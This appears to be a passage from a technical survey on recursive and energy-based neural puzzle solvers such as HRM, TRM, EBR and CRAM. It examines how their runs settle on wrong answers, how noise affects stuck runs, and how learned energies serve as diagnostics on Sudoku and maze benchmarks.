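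A user deciding which answers to trust needs a correlation across puzzles. Corbett and colleagues report that withholding the tenth of answers with the highest entropy raises accuracy to 100 percent on the full test set and 99.7 percent on the harder group. About 14 percent of the answers in the harder group were wrong, so discarding a tenth of the puzzles could raise accuracy there to at most about 95 percent. The tenth probably refers to cells, in which case the rule discards more than a tenth of the puzzles.

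Corbett and colleagues also compare the entropy at the end of the runs with its average over all the steps. On puzzles that the method eventually solves, the final entropy is lower, so the runs come to agree. On unsolved puzzles, the two are about equal on average, and on some the final entropy is higher. They infer that the runs keep exploring rather than settling on a stable wrong answer. But entropy only measures disagreement between runs, and sixteen runs that had each settled on a different wrong board would also disagree to the end. Telling the two cases apart requires following individual runs.

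## Runs that settle on wrong answers, and what happens when they are disturbed

A selection test shows which runs end on the right answer, but not what the others were doing. A wrong run may have stopped at a spurious fixed point, be cycling through the same states, or need only a few more updates. Several groups have therefore followed individual runs of HRM and TRM, and some have disturbed the stuck ones to see whether they recover.

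### Sudden drops behind a smooth average

Ren and Liu measured HRM's loss on Sudoku-Extreme after each update. The loss is the error that training reduces, and computing it requires the solution. Averaged over the test puzzles, the loss falls smoothly, as it would if every update improved the answer a little. On a single puzzle, however, it drops quickly at first, stays flat for many updates, and then either suddenly falls to zero or stays flat until the run ends.

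The average hides the jumps because they come at different times on different puzzles. Suppose every puzzle starts with a loss of 0.3, and each update solves 10 percent of the unsolved puzzles, taking their loss to zero. After k updates the average loss is 0.3 × 0.9ᵏ. The average would be the same if each update instead cut every puzzle's loss by 10 percent. After seven updates it is 0.143 in both cases, but with jumps, 48 percent of the puzzles still have a loss of 0.3 and the rest have zero. A histogram of the puzzles' losses at a single update would show the difference. Averaging a residual or energy hides jumps in the same way.

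Ren and Liu sort single runs into four types, using plots of the latent state on two principal components.

| Type | Path of the latent state | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | Reaches the solution within a few updates and stays | Right |
| Non-trivial success | Lingers near one point for many updates, then leaps away | Right |
| Trivial failure | Wanders or oscillates | Wrong |
| Non-trivial failure | Converges to a fixed point | Wrong |

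They show an example of each type but do not count them. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) describes similar quick and delayed successes in TRM on pencil puzzles, though the failed runs there oscillate within a bounded region without converging. In a delayed success, the halting score stays negative through the flat stretch and jumps at the same update as the accuracy. Over 100 validation puzzles, the score ended near +6 on average for right answers and −6 for wrong ones, which correspond to estimated probabilities of being right of 99.8 and 0.2 percent. On these puzzles, the halting score can be used to distinguish flat runs with right answers from flat runs with wrong ones.

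Ren and Liu conclude from the sudden drops that HRM is "guessing" rather than reasoning. But a flat loss shows only that the decoded answer is not improving, and the state may still be changing in ways that matter later. In Buehlmaier's copying task, for example, the loss could stay flat until the symbol reaches the output position, even though every earlier loop was needed to move it there.

### Wrong answers as local minima of a conflict count

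For one non-trivial success, Ren and Liu located the wrong point where the run lingered and the correct point where it ended. They then started HRM from many states on a plane through both points. Runs that started closer to the correct point reached it in one or two updates, while those that started closer to the wrong point stayed near it for long and varying periods, and some never left.

To explain why the wrong point holds a run, they propose a scalar that anyone can compute without the solution. For a decoded board ŷ, it counts repeated digits:

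C(ŷ) = Σᵤ Σ_d max(count(d, u) − 1, 0)

Here u runs over the 27 rows, columns and boxes, d runs over the digits, and count(d, u) is how often d appears in u. C is zero exactly when the board breaks no Sudoku rule.

A board can be a local minimum of C and still be wrong. Suppose two digits that share both a row and a box are swapped on a solved board. The row and the box remain legal, but two columns now each contain a repeated digit, so C is 2. Correcting only one of the two cells repairs one column but repeats a digit in both the row and the box, so C rises to 3. Every other single-cell change also raises C, so a solver that changed one cell at a time and never let C rise would be stuck on this board.

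Ren and Liu found a similar barrier in HRM. Along the straight line from the wrong point to the correct one, C rises slightly before it falls to zero. They call it "premature" to say that HRM minimises C. They mapped C around two points for one puzzle, which does not test whether HRM's updates generally lower C.

C also does not measure whether a board keeps the given digits. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows a TRM run that has settled on a board with legal rows, columns and boxes but one changed clue. C is at its lowest possible value, zero, for that board, so a local minimum of C cannot explain the failure.

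### Correct answers that do not last

HRM can also reach a correct answer and lose it. On the hard puzzles of Sudoku-Extreme, HRM kept the solution once it found it. Ren and Liu also gave HRM boards with only one row or one cell blank, and it held the correct answer on only about 75 percent of these. Sometimes it solved the board in the first two updates and then changed correct cells to wrong ones, and in a few cases it never filled any blank correctly.

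They trace this to the training data, which contains very hard puzzles and almost no nearly finished boards. HRM's training also treats each update separately, so it does little to directly train the model to leave a finished board unchanged. To fix this, they added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with a random share of the blanks filled in. This removed the failures on near-complete boards and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0 to 59.9 percent.

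The modest gain suggests that most of HRM's Sudoku failures have another cause. A model can keep every correct answer it reaches and still rarely reach one. On Maze-Hard, however, Ren and Liu identify the inability to stay in one state as the main cause of failure, and spurious attractors as a rarer one. Successful maze runs nearly always find the route in the first few updates, so delayed successes are rare.

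Some maze answers were marked wrong only because they differed from the route in the dataset. When Sghaier and colleagues accepted any shortest route, TRM's accuracy on Maze-Hard rose from 83.8 to 90.8 percent, so about 43 percent of the answers counted as failures were equally short routes.

### Saddles near almost-correct answers

The wrong point in a non-trivial success is better described as a saddle, a fixed point that draws states in along some directions and pushes them away along others. Ren and Liu call it an attractor, but HRM's updates contain no randomness, so a run that eventually leaves a point was never in that point's basin.

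Adding a second number, w, to the toy map gives a saddle at (0, 0), which attracts along w and repels along z. As before, z follows f(z) = 1.5z − z³, while w halves at every update. Suppose the decoder gives the right answer only when z is above 0.5. From a start of (0.001, 1), the step length falls from 0.50 to 0.009 by update 7, because w has almost vanished and z has barely grown. It then climbs to 0.136 before falling for good, and the answer becomes right at update 16. A rule that stops when the step length is below 0.01 would end this run after six updates, with the wrong answer. Starting z a thousand times closer to zero would delay the right answer by about 17 more updates.

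In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that saddles of this kind explain why recursive reasoners take so long on hard problems. They fixed a model and a puzzle, varied only the starting state over a 200-by-200 grid, and recorded how many updates passed before the decoded answer stopped changing. They tested Equilibrium Reasoners on Sudoku, FPRM on mazes, the looped language model Parcae on arithmetic puzzles and TRM on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI.

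On easy puzzles, runs from neighbouring starting points took similar times to settle. On hard puzzles, the settling times formed patterns with detail at ever finer scales, so a tiny change in the starting point could greatly change how long a run took. In some models the detail faded at higher magnification, so not all the patterns are true fractals. Lai and colleagues call this behaviour transient chaos, meaning that the runs magnify small differences for a while but still end at the same fixed point.

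Slow runs took detours past saddles, where the states decoded to nearly correct answers. In Sudoku, these were boards with a few repeated digits, and in mazes, they were routes into dead ends. To find where runs diverge, Lai and colleagues used the fast Lyapunov indicator, a quantity from the study of asteroid orbits. They estimated it as the largest difference, at any moment, between the decoded states of runs that started close together. The indicator is higher for puzzles in which the decoded answer changes more often.

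That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities come from decoded answers, and neighbouring runs have more chances to differ when answers change often. Similarly, the measured complexity of the timing patterns rises with the average settling time, but settling times cannot vary much on a puzzle where every run settles within three updates. The decoded boards and the diverging paths support the saddle explanation more directly.

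To study how saddles arise in training, Lai and colleagues also trained a small looped transformer to solve eight equations in eight unknowns with arithmetic modulo 3, which gives 6,561 candidate answers. For most of the first 150,000 training steps, runs moved smoothly to the nearest of several stable fixed points, usually a wrong one. Then the wrong fixed points lost their stability and became saddles, and runs began to pass close to them and go on to the right answer. Chaos appeared at the same stage, but only in the unknowns that need several steps of elimination.

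The main statistics exclude cases where fewer than 90 percent of the starts reached the final solution or more than 1 percent ran out of updates. The results therefore explain delays on puzzles the models usually solve, but do not show how often a run stays wrong permanently.

### What 4,320 failed runs were doing

To study permanent failures, Shi and colleagues let a trained TRM continue on every unsolved Sudoku-Extreme puzzle under a shared budget that averaged 6,400 updates per puzzle. Solved puzzles stopped early, so the rest received far more updates, over 2.9 million in several cases. At the end, 4,320 puzzles remained unsolved, about 1 percent of the test set.

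They classified each run by the motion of its latent state, using these tests:

| Test | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Near-fixed point | Relative residual at the last state and over 16 successive updates | At most 0.0000025, ten times the rounding error |
| Periodic motion | Smallest number of updates, up to 64, that brings the state back to itself | The same tolerance |
| 0–1 test for chaos | A statistic K, close to 0 for regular motion and 1 for chaos | At most 0.2 for regular motion, at least 0.8 for irregular |
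| Growth of a disturbance | Average logarithmic growth per update over up to 64 updates | Above 0.05 for irregular motion |

The 0–1 test needs only one number from each state, and Shi and colleagues used the state's component along a fixed random direction. The test moves a point in a plane, using these numbers as successive step lengths and turning the point by a constant angle after each step. The point stays within a bounded area if the numbers repeat regularly, but if they are chaotic it drifts like a random walk, and its squared distance from the start grows steadily with time. K measures how closely that growth follows a straight line. Shi and colleagues took the median K over 100 turning angles.

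Of the 4,320 failures, 239 stayed near a wrong fixed point, 4,073 kept moving irregularly, two were periodic, and six fit none of these classes. A run can count as irregular by passing either of the last two tests, which sometimes disagree, so the label does not prove that the run is chaotic. These proportions apply only to the most persistent failures. TRM normally runs for up to 16 updates, and most runs that are wrong after 16 do not stay wrong, so they may be passing saddles.

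For the 239, Shi and colleagues estimated the spectral radius, which should be below 1 if small disturbances die out. The median was 0.919 and the largest was 0.9945. The estimate had stabilised for only 128 of the 239, so the evidence for true local attraction is firmer for those.

Efstathiou and Balwani (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, described failed TRM runs on Sudoku-Extreme as levelling off at "stable high-loss attractors". They also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a state into many features, only a few of them active at once. The features formed an early hypothesis about the board and then became roughly periodic. These findings are compatible with the small number of failed runs that end near a fixed point, because the loss can level off while the state keeps changing.

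Motion does not imply a wrong answer either. Shi and colleagues show a right and a wrong final answer for every kind of motion:

| Motion at the end | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Near-fixed | Sudoku, residual 0.0000002 | Sudoku, residual near the rounding error |
| Periodic | Tapa, period 7, residual 0.13 | Light-Up, period 3, residual 0.29 |
| Regular but not periodic | Heyawake, residual 0.018 | Nurikabe, residual well above the tolerance |
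| Irregular | Nurikabe, residual 0.26 | Heyawake, residual 0.026 |

Tapa, Light-Up, Heyawake and Nurikabe are pencil puzzles in which the solver shades cells or places lamps. In the Light-Up run, each update still moved the state by 29 percent of its length, yet the final answer was right. Shi and colleagues chose these runs to show what can happen, not "their prevalence across tasks". They checked only the final answer, so a moving run in the right-hand column may have passed through wrong answers shortly before.

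### Noise after a run has settled

If a wrong state is at a saddle, a small push should help the run leave it. Shi and colleagues tested this on the 239 near-fixed failures by adding random noise to the whole latent state and running 64 more updates. They used 16 random draws per puzzle at each of seven noise levels, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the state's length.

| Noise, relative to the state's length | Kept the same wrong answer | Found a right answer at any update | State returned to its old neighbourhood |
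|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 75.0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 43.8% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 6.8% |

At high noise, some of the states that did not count as returning may still have been moving back towards their old neighbourhood. To count as a return, a state had to come within at most about 0.004 percent of its length of that neighbourhood. A deviation as large as the state itself, multiplied by 0.919 at each update, would still be 0.45 percent of the state's length after 64 updates, over a hundred times too large. Other states may have moved to different points that decode to the same wrong board.

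The irregular failures resisted noise almost as well. At the highest noise level, 0.13 percent of their final answers were right, and nearly all the states ended in the region they had occupied before.

Correct states behave the same way. In a separate group of solved Sudoku puzzles whose states were near a fixed point, adding noise as large as the state never changed the answer, but only 3.2 percent of the states returned to their old neighbourhood. A test that disturbs a run and checks whether the answer changes would therefore accept both the right and the wrong answers in these groups.

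The spectral radius does not distinguish correct states from wrong ones either. For 203 of the 239 failed puzzles, Shi and colleagues found a correct near-fixed state under the same input. The median radius was 0.918 at these correct states and 0.919 at the wrong ones, although most of the individual estimates had not stabilised. So, as far as the numerical tests can show, at least 85 percent of the failed puzzles have both correct and spurious attractors. Under Huang and colleagues' classification, restarts should help most in this kind of landscape.

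### Why early noise works better

Restarts do help, and so does noise, provided it comes early. Sghaier and colleagues took a puzzle that TRM fails and ran it 100 times with noise at every update from the start. Eight of the runs found the solution. They then varied the timing of the noise on pencil puzzles, with 25 runs per puzzle:

| When the noise is added | Puzzles with at least one correct run |
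|---|---|
| Every update | 94.4% |
| Only at the start | 93.6% |
| Only in the second half of the run | 85.9% |

A single run without noise solved 81.2 percent. Noise at the start therefore produced nearly all of the gain. Efstathiou and Balwani also improved TRM by adding noise only to the initial answer, and observed that runs diverge within the first few updates and end in minima that depend on the starting point. Shi and colleagues found that, on puzzles that TRM eventually fails, the chance that noise leads to a solution drops sharply after only two updates.

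The direction of a push matters as well as its timing. When Shi and colleagues used the known solution to choose the direction, some stuck runs recovered. Runs can therefore escape wrong basins, but a random push in a space of many thousands of dimensions almost never goes in a direction that lets them.

Changing the input is another way to disturb a run. Relabelling the digits of a Sudoku, for example by swapping the 1s and 5s, gives an equivalent puzzle, but HRM processes it as a new input. Ren and Liu ran HRM on nine relabelled versions of each puzzle and took a majority vote among the runs that halted, which raised accuracy from 55.0 to 73.2 percent. They avoided adding noise to the latent state because it usually disrupted HRM's runs, although it did not usually disrupt TRM's.

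Shi and colleagues instead filled in one extra cell as a hypothesis and ran TRM on the modified puzzle. On near-fixed failures, 74 percent of attempts succeeded when TRM started fresh and the hypothesis matched the solution. None of the 3,824 attempts that started from the stuck state succeeded, whether or not the hypothesis was right.

The toy map shows how a change of input could remove a wrong fixed point altogether. Add a constant push c from the input:

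f(z) = 1.5z − z³ + c

As c grows from zero, the wrong fixed point at −0.707 and the unstable one at zero move towards each other. They meet and vanish at c = 0.136, and above that value a run that starts at −0.707 moves to the correct side. It stays there when c returns to zero. Shi and colleagues proved, with computer assistance, that wrong attracting fixed points vanish in this way in small networks trained on 4-by-4 Sudoku when the input changes continuously. In the full-sized model, 98 percent of attempts to free a stuck state with a single extra digit stayed near a fixed point with the same wrong answer.

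### Reading a flat trace

Huang and colleagues found that low residuals go with high accuracy, which is compatible with the existence of wrong fixed points if they are rare. The 239 near-fixed failures make up 0.06 percent of the Sudoku-Extreme test set, while 431 of 450 puzzles in a control sample reached a correct near-fixed state. If that sample is typical, fewer than one in a thousand of this TRM's settled runs end on a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues studied a different model, the Equilibrium Reasoner, but their result would make sense if wrong fixed points were similarly rare there.

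On the few puzzles that have both correct and wrong attractors, the residual barely helps distinguish right runs from wrong ones. It falls to near the limit of numerical precision in both, at similar rates, so choosing the run with the lowest residual is close to choosing at random. On tasks where the state keeps changing in correct runs, like the Light-Up example, a strict residual threshold would also reject correct answers.

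How likely a run that has gone flat is to still reach the right answer depends on the task. Shi and colleagues compared TRM's standard runs of up to 16 updates with runs of 6,400, and counted a puzzle as solved if any answer along the longer run was right. On Sudoku-Extreme, accuracy rose from 86.0 to 98.2 percent, so the longer runs solved 87 percent of the puzzles that the standard runs had failed. Accuracy rose from 72.8 to 75.4 percent on Tapa and stayed at 91.6 percent on Maze-Hard.

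A longer flat stretch also makes eventual success less likely. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of puzzles, with a 30 percent chance at each update, and can never solve the rest. A run that is still flat after 5 updates has a 20 percent chance of ever succeeding, and after 10 updates the chance is 4 percent. A user would have to estimate these rates from puzzles with known answers, because they cannot be determined from the trace of one run.

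| What is flat | What the run may be doing | What would narrow it down |
|---|---|---|
| An average over many puzzles | Single runs may be jumping at different times | Plots of single runs |
| The decoded answer or its conflict count | Resting, cycling, moving irregularly or passing a saddle | The residual |
| The residual, at a high level | Cycling or moving irregularly, with a right or wrong answer | A test for periodic returns, and a check of the answer |
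| The residual, near zero | Resting at a right or wrong attractor, or passing a saddle | A small push to detect a saddle, and a check of the answer |

If the residual stays near zero and the answer persists after a perturbation, more updates in the same run are unlikely to change it. If a rule check or the halting score then rejects the answer, starting a new run is a better use of the remaining computation.

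## Training experiments: models built to lower an energy

Most of the scalars so far describe networks that do not use them to compute updates. A designer can instead train a network to output an energy and make every update a step down its slope. Researchers can then use the same energy to decide when to stop the run and to rank the finished candidates. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that such an energy can refine a candidate as well as select among several.

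### Descent on a learned energy

Let E(x, y) be a network that takes a problem x and a candidate answer y and returns one number. Inference starts from a random y and repeats

y(k+1) = y(k) − λ ∇E(x, y(k)),

where ∇E is the gradient with respect to y and λ is the step size. Some models use a latent state z in place of y and decode the answer from it.

If the steps are small enough, E falls whatever the network has learned, even if its weights are still random. With larger steps, E can rise, as it did when the toy map overshot its minimum.

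Methods differ in how they handle steps that might raise the energy. Du, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization* (IREM), tune λ at test time until the energy decreases smoothly, so their traces are smooth partly because of the tuning. Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (IRED), compute the energy after each proposed step and keep the step only if the energy has fallen. Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, add random noise before every step and make no such check, so their energy can rise.

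### Two ways to train an energy

Contrastive training compares a right answer with a wrong one. In IRED it works as follows:

1. Take a problem x and its correct answer y⁺.
2. Corrupt y⁺ to make a wrong answer y⁻.
3. Add the same random noise to both.
4. Compute their energies, E⁺ and E⁻.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss L = −log [ e^(−E⁺) / (e^(−E⁺) + e^(−E⁻)) ], which equals log(1 + e^(E⁺ − E⁻)).

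If the correct answer has energy 2 and the wrong one has energy 1, L is 1.31, and the loss pushes E⁺ down and E⁻ up, each with a strength of 0.73. Once the correct answer's energy is 3 lower than the wrong one's, both L and the strength are about 0.05. The loss depends only on the energy gap between the two answers in a pair, so a wrong answer that the corruption never produces can keep a lower energy than the correct one.

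The other method trains through the descent. The model takes a few steps from a random start, and the loss measures how far the result is from the correct answer. Working out how each weight affected the result requires derivatives of a gradient, which makes training computationally demanding. The loss contains no energy values, so any E whose slope leads to the right answer gives a low loss, even if E is lower at some wrong answer.

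### IREM and IRED

IREM learns an energy that scores a problem together with a candidate answer, such as two matrices and their proposed sum. It trains through five steps of descent on this energy. To keep longer runs from drifting, Du, Li and colleagues start some training runs from the end points of earlier ones. This cut the error on the shortest-path task from 0.049 to 0.029.

IREM was compared with feedforward, recurrent and other iterative networks of about the same size. On matrix additions with larger numbers than in training, its mean squared error was 0.002, against 0.158 for the best of the others. On harder versions of matrix completion and inversion, its error was only 1 to 2 percent lower. It also did poorly on problems whose answers take discrete values, which include most puzzles.

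IRED uses ten energies, ordered from smooth to sharp, and descends each in turn. Its main loss adds noise to a correct answer and trains the gradient of the energy E to match that noise, so that a downhill step removes the noise. This shapes the slope around correct answers but does not make them the lowest points. IRED and *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization* (2025) both note this problem and add a contrastive loss to address it.

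Du, Mao and Tenenbaum trained IRED on Sudoku boards with 31 to 42 given digits and tested it on harder ones with 17 to 34. They then measured what each part contributed:

| Percentage of boards solved | Boards like those in training | Harder boards |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy denoising steps, as in a diffusion model | 97.0 | 35.0 |
| One descent step per energy | 98.8 | 45.1 |
| Several descent steps per energy | 99.3 | 59.7 |
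| Several steps and the contrastive loss | 99.4 | 62.1 |

On harder boards, the extra steps added 14.6 points and the contrastive loss added 2.4. IREM solved 24.6 percent of these boards. In some of IRED's failures, an invalid board had lower energy than the correct one, so better descent would not have helped.

### Energy-Based Transformers

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to text and images. The model assigns an energy to a context paired with a candidate prediction, which for text is a probability distribution over the next token. It starts with a random prediction and adjusts it by gradient descent to lower the energy. Training backpropagates through the descent steps, as in IREM, and needs no labels beyond the data itself.

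For text, Gladstone and colleagues compared their energy-based model with Transformer++, a standard recipe for feedforward transformers. As they increased the data, model size or computation, the energy-based model's performance improved at up to a 35 percent higher rate. A model that improves faster can still perform worse at the sizes tested. On language, extra computation at inference helped the energy-based model 29 percent more than it helped Transformer++, which uses a fixed amount of computation on each token and so could make little use of more.

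On image denoising, the model beat diffusion transformers with 99 percent fewer forward passes. Each descent step also needs a backward pass to compute the gradient, so counting forward passes understates the computation required. These results show that the approach can work outside puzzles. They provide less evidence about the energy as a diagnostic, and in Zhao and Tang's test, choosing the lowest-energy candidate from such a model hardly improved predictions.

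### Energy-Based Reasoners

Chen and colleagues brought the energy into a recursive reasoner. An Energy-Based Reasoner (EBR) has a small transformer similar to TRM's, but the transformer outputs an energy for each cell instead of the next state. The total, E(z; x), scores the latent state z. One update is

z(k+1) = Π[ z̃ − α ∇E(z̃; x) ], with z̃ = z(k) + σξ,

where ξ is random noise, α is the step size, and Π rescales each cell's vector to a standard length. On Sudoku, σ falls from 0.4 to 0.05 over a run. Part of any fall in E may come from this schedule, since a state with less noise can sit lower.

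EBR's training combines two losses, and neither contains the value of E. The first measures errors in the decoded answer over the last seven steps of each training segment. The second turns the relative residual r into a score

p = 1 / (1 + e^((r − δ)/κ))

and trains p to be high when the final answer is right and low when it is wrong. With the Sudoku settings, δ = 0.25 and κ = 0.05, a residual of 0.15 gives a score of 0.88 and a residual of 0.35 gives 0.12. Runs with wrong answers are thus trained to keep moving.

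With 1.8 million parameters, EBR solved 99.4 percent of Sudoku-Extreme in one run, and 99.9 percent when Chen and colleagues ran it five times and kept the lowest-energy answer. The Equilibrium Reasoner needed 128 runs to reach 99.8 percent. Chen and colleagues report that EBR used up to 345 times less computation at similar accuracy. That figure compares eight EBR runs with early stopping to 128 Equilibrium Reasoner runs of 64 rounds each, and early stopping alone accounts for a factor of 10.8.

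The gain from selecting runs by energy is better evidence about the energy than the falling energy curves are. Correct runs end at lower energies on average, but that comparison mixes easy and hard puzzles. Choosing the lowest-energy run of each puzzle avoids this problem, and it removed about five-sixths of the errors. It also beat choosing the run with the smallest gradient or residual, and came close to the oracle. No loss term required correct states to have lower energy, so training through descent produced this relationship.

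Mazes are a harder case. On Maze-Hard, EBR scored 87.4 percent, or 94.1 percent when any shortest route counted as correct. In an early version, cells on the route contributed negative energy, so a long detour could have lower energy than the shortest path. Chen and colleagues fixed this by making every cell's contribution non-negative. The energy trace alone would have looked normal, but they could spot the fault because they knew the correct routes.

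### An energy that learns in milliseconds

*Energy-Based Reasoners* uses a transformer to compute E. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, went back to Hopfield's form, where the energy is a sum of costs for pairs of cells. For a completed board y, it is

E(y) = Σ Kᵢⱼ(yᵢ, yⱼ) + Σ Bᵢ(yᵢ),

with the first sum over all pairs of cells. Kᵢⱼ is a learned table of costs for the values in cells i and j, and Bᵢ holds learned costs for the values in cell i alone. They call the model CRAM.

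Training never runs the solver. For each blank cell of a solved puzzle, the loss compares the correct board with the boards that differ only in that cell, and lowers the energy of the correct one relative to them. This method is called pseudolikelihood. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington compared CRAM with looped models that they mostly retrained themselves:

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme solved (percent) | Maze-Unique solved (percent) | Training time, Sudoku | Operations per Sudoku |
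|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 85.7 | 92.2 | 2.5 hours | 410 billion |
| Equilibrium Reasoner | 99.5 | 93.0 | 2.0 hours | 211 trillion |
| EBR | 99.9 | 89.8 | 2.8 hours | 337 billion |
| CRAM | 99.996 | 100 | 0.04 seconds | 2 billion |
| CRAM with weights set by hand | 100 | 100 | None | 0.1 billion |

The learned weights can be interpreted directly. In every Sudoku training run, they penalized equal digits in all 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box, and in no others, although the network had received no information about rows, columns or boxes.

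A pairwise energy can express the rules of Sudoku exactly with a single weight value (last row of the table), and training only has to find it. This explains much of the result. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington warn that success on these puzzles does not show that a model can handle harder tasks. The basic CRAM solved none of the Maze-Hard puzzles, where choosing between two sides of a loop depends on distances to the goal. It reached 99.9 percent after they added a hidden layer designed to represent those distances.

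They also prove that E never rises under CRAM's continuous-time dynamics. The proof does not cover the Sudoku results, because the Sudoku solver changes one cell at a time with some randomness and can raise E to escape local minima. On Maze-Unique, the solver has no such randomness. It starts with every open cell marked as part of the route, and each move unmarks the tip of a dead end and lowers E.

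The maze energy has a surprising property, which is that an empty board has lower energy than the correct route. Two neighbouring cells are enough to show how pseudolikelihood allows this. Suppose that each cell on the route costs 2, and that two neighbours on the route together earn back 3:

| Cells on the route | Energy |
|---|---|
| Both (correct) | 1 |
| One | 2 |
| Neither | 0 |

Changing either cell alone raises the energy, so the correct pair is a local minimum. Training never compares it with the empty pair. CRAM finds the route because of where it starts: a search that begins with both cells on stops at the right answer. Ranking boards by energy would fail because the empty board has the lowest energy overall.

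Another experiment kept CRAM's formula for E fixed and trained it in twelve ways. On Sudoku, the model trained with pseudolikelihood solved nearly every test puzzle after a fraction of a second of training. Training through all ten steps of the descent reached 48.8 percent accuracy after about five hours, and a method that differentiates at the fixed point reached 0.5 percent. The same proof of descent applies to all twelve energies, so the differences in accuracy come from training.

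### When descent does not help

The least successful experiments are as informative as the best ones. Johansson (2026), in *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories*, trained small networks on three tasks. An encoder turns the problem into a vector h, descent adjusts a sequence of latent states z₁ to z_T, and a decoder reads the answer from the last of them. The energy scores how well each state fits h, how well neighbouring states fit each other, and how smoothly the sequence moves. The loss is

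max(0, E(h, z⁺) − E(h, z⁻) + m),

where z⁺ is a reference sequence, and z⁻ is either a noisy copy of it or a result of descent. The loss is zero once the reference is lower by the margin m.

| Task | Energy during descent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Fell steadily on all five plotted problems | 0–3% with or without descent |
| Logic formulas | Fell steadily on all five plotted problems | About 95% without descent, 56% with it |
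| Arithmetic | Flat | Near zero with or without descent |

On shortest paths, the energy fell monotonically although the model almost never found the answer. On arithmetic, the final energy correlated only weakly (0.073) with the size of the error. Neither result can show much about energies in capable models, because these networks failed at both tasks even without descent.

The logic result is more interesting, because the model could do the task before descent and did it worse afterwards. Johansson attributes the drop mainly to the decoder, which was trained on h but not on the states that descent produces. The energy had learned which sequences resemble the reference ones, without any signal from the decoder about which states give correct answers.

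But descent may not be the only cause. Only z₁ starts at h, while the other states start as small random noise, so the decoder reads an unfamiliar state in z_T even before the first step. This would fit one of Johansson's plots, where accuracy stays level over 200 steps while the energy falls. Decoding z_T before any descent would separate the two causes.

The drop is also hard to interpret. Johansson defines the measure as the share of clauses satisfied, but a random assignment satisfies 87.5 percent of three-variable clauses on average, so either the answers after descent were much worse than random guesses, or the figure is the share of whole formulas satisfied. Johansson proposes training the decoder on descended states as well, or penalising their distance from h, but reports no results for either.

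EBR and IREM avoid this mismatch by training on states that their own descent reaches. IRED and CRAM avoid it by scoring answers directly, so they have no separate decoder that the mismatch could affect.

### Learning the step number

An energy can also satisfy a contrastive loss by detecting an incidental difference between good and bad examples. If the good examples are late states of a run and the bad ones are early states, the step number is enough to tell them apart.

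Suppose that a model's accuracy rises from 10 percent after one update to 80 percent after 16, and that the norm of its latent state grows slightly with each update. An energy head could estimate the step from the norm and output a lower energy for later steps. The energy would then fall smoothly on every run and correlate strongly with accuracy across steps, but at step 16 it would be the same for the 80 percent of runs with right answers and the 20 percent with wrong ones. Rescaling the state to a fixed norm removes this cue, but another direction in the state could still encode the step number, as the steadily drifting tokens in Huginn might.

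IRED's contrastive loss removes the elapsed-time cue because both answers in a pair have the same noise and are scored with the same one of the ten energies. CRAM's training has no steps, so it doesn't provide this cue. EBR varies the number and size of its steps in training, and its energy can be used successfully to choose among runs of the same puzzle, which shows that it reflects more than elapsed time. Johansson's loss allows a related shortcut. When every bad example is either noisy or produced by descent, an energy can learn to detect noise or signs of descent without learning which answers are wrong.

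### Arguments for and against building the energy in

The main argument for training a model to lower an energy is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Du, Li and colleagues use logic formulas as their example. An energy that counts unsatisfied clauses is quick to compute, while finding an assignment that satisfies every clause probably takes exponential time in the worst case. A network that learns the check could therefore be much smaller than one that outputs the solution directly. Gladstone and colleagues add that a checker may transfer better to larger problems, because the test for a valid path through a maze stays the same as the maze grows.

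A model trained to lower an energy still has to search for the minimum, and Du, Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could in principle take as many steps as solving the problem another way. Even a correct energy can have bad local minima, as the conflict count does in Sudoku. A learned check can also be wrong, as it was for detours in EBR.

The usual reply is that unconstrained updates are more expressive, since most update maps are not descent steps on any energy. In a plain descent step, a nudge to entry i changes the update of entry j by as much as the same nudge to j changes the update of i. Near a fixed point, this symmetry rules out spirals and rotation. An unconstrained network can use both, and Miyato and colleagues found rotation useful in AKOrN.

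To test this, Chen and colleagues replaced EBR's descent step with a directly learned update. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme fell from 99.0 to 60.1 percent in a single run. The two networks were nearly the same size, but the replacement kept the noise, normalisation and training losses that suited the energy version. Other unconstrained models score far above 60 percent. Removing the convergence loss while keeping the energy lowered accuracy even more, to 45.3 percent.

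In tests by Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, Tiny Recursive Message Passing, whose updates don't follow an energy, matched EBR's 99.9 percent accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme. On Maze-Unique it scored 99.2 percent to EBR's 89.8, though EBR used settings from Maze-Hard. So a model with a built-in energy can be very accurate, but nothing yet shows that the energy is necessary. Chen and colleagues tested only structured puzzles, so it is unknown whether the lost expressiveness matters on harder tasks.

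### Whether an optimised scalar is still a check

When a network's updates ignore the scalar, a steady fall is informative because the scalar could have risen instead. IRED discards every step that would raise the energy, so its algorithm rules out a rise whether or not the reasoning is going well. The final energy can still be informative, but minimizing it is more likely to make it misleading than only measuring it.

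Suppose an energy equals the number of wrong cells plus an irrelevant quantity u. If u stays near zero in ordinary runs, the energy ranks boards almost perfectly. The energy can stop being a good diagnostic once a model optimises it, because descent will lower u if that is easier than correcting cells. If u falls to −5, a board with two wrong cells has an energy of −3, lower than that of a correct board with u at zero.

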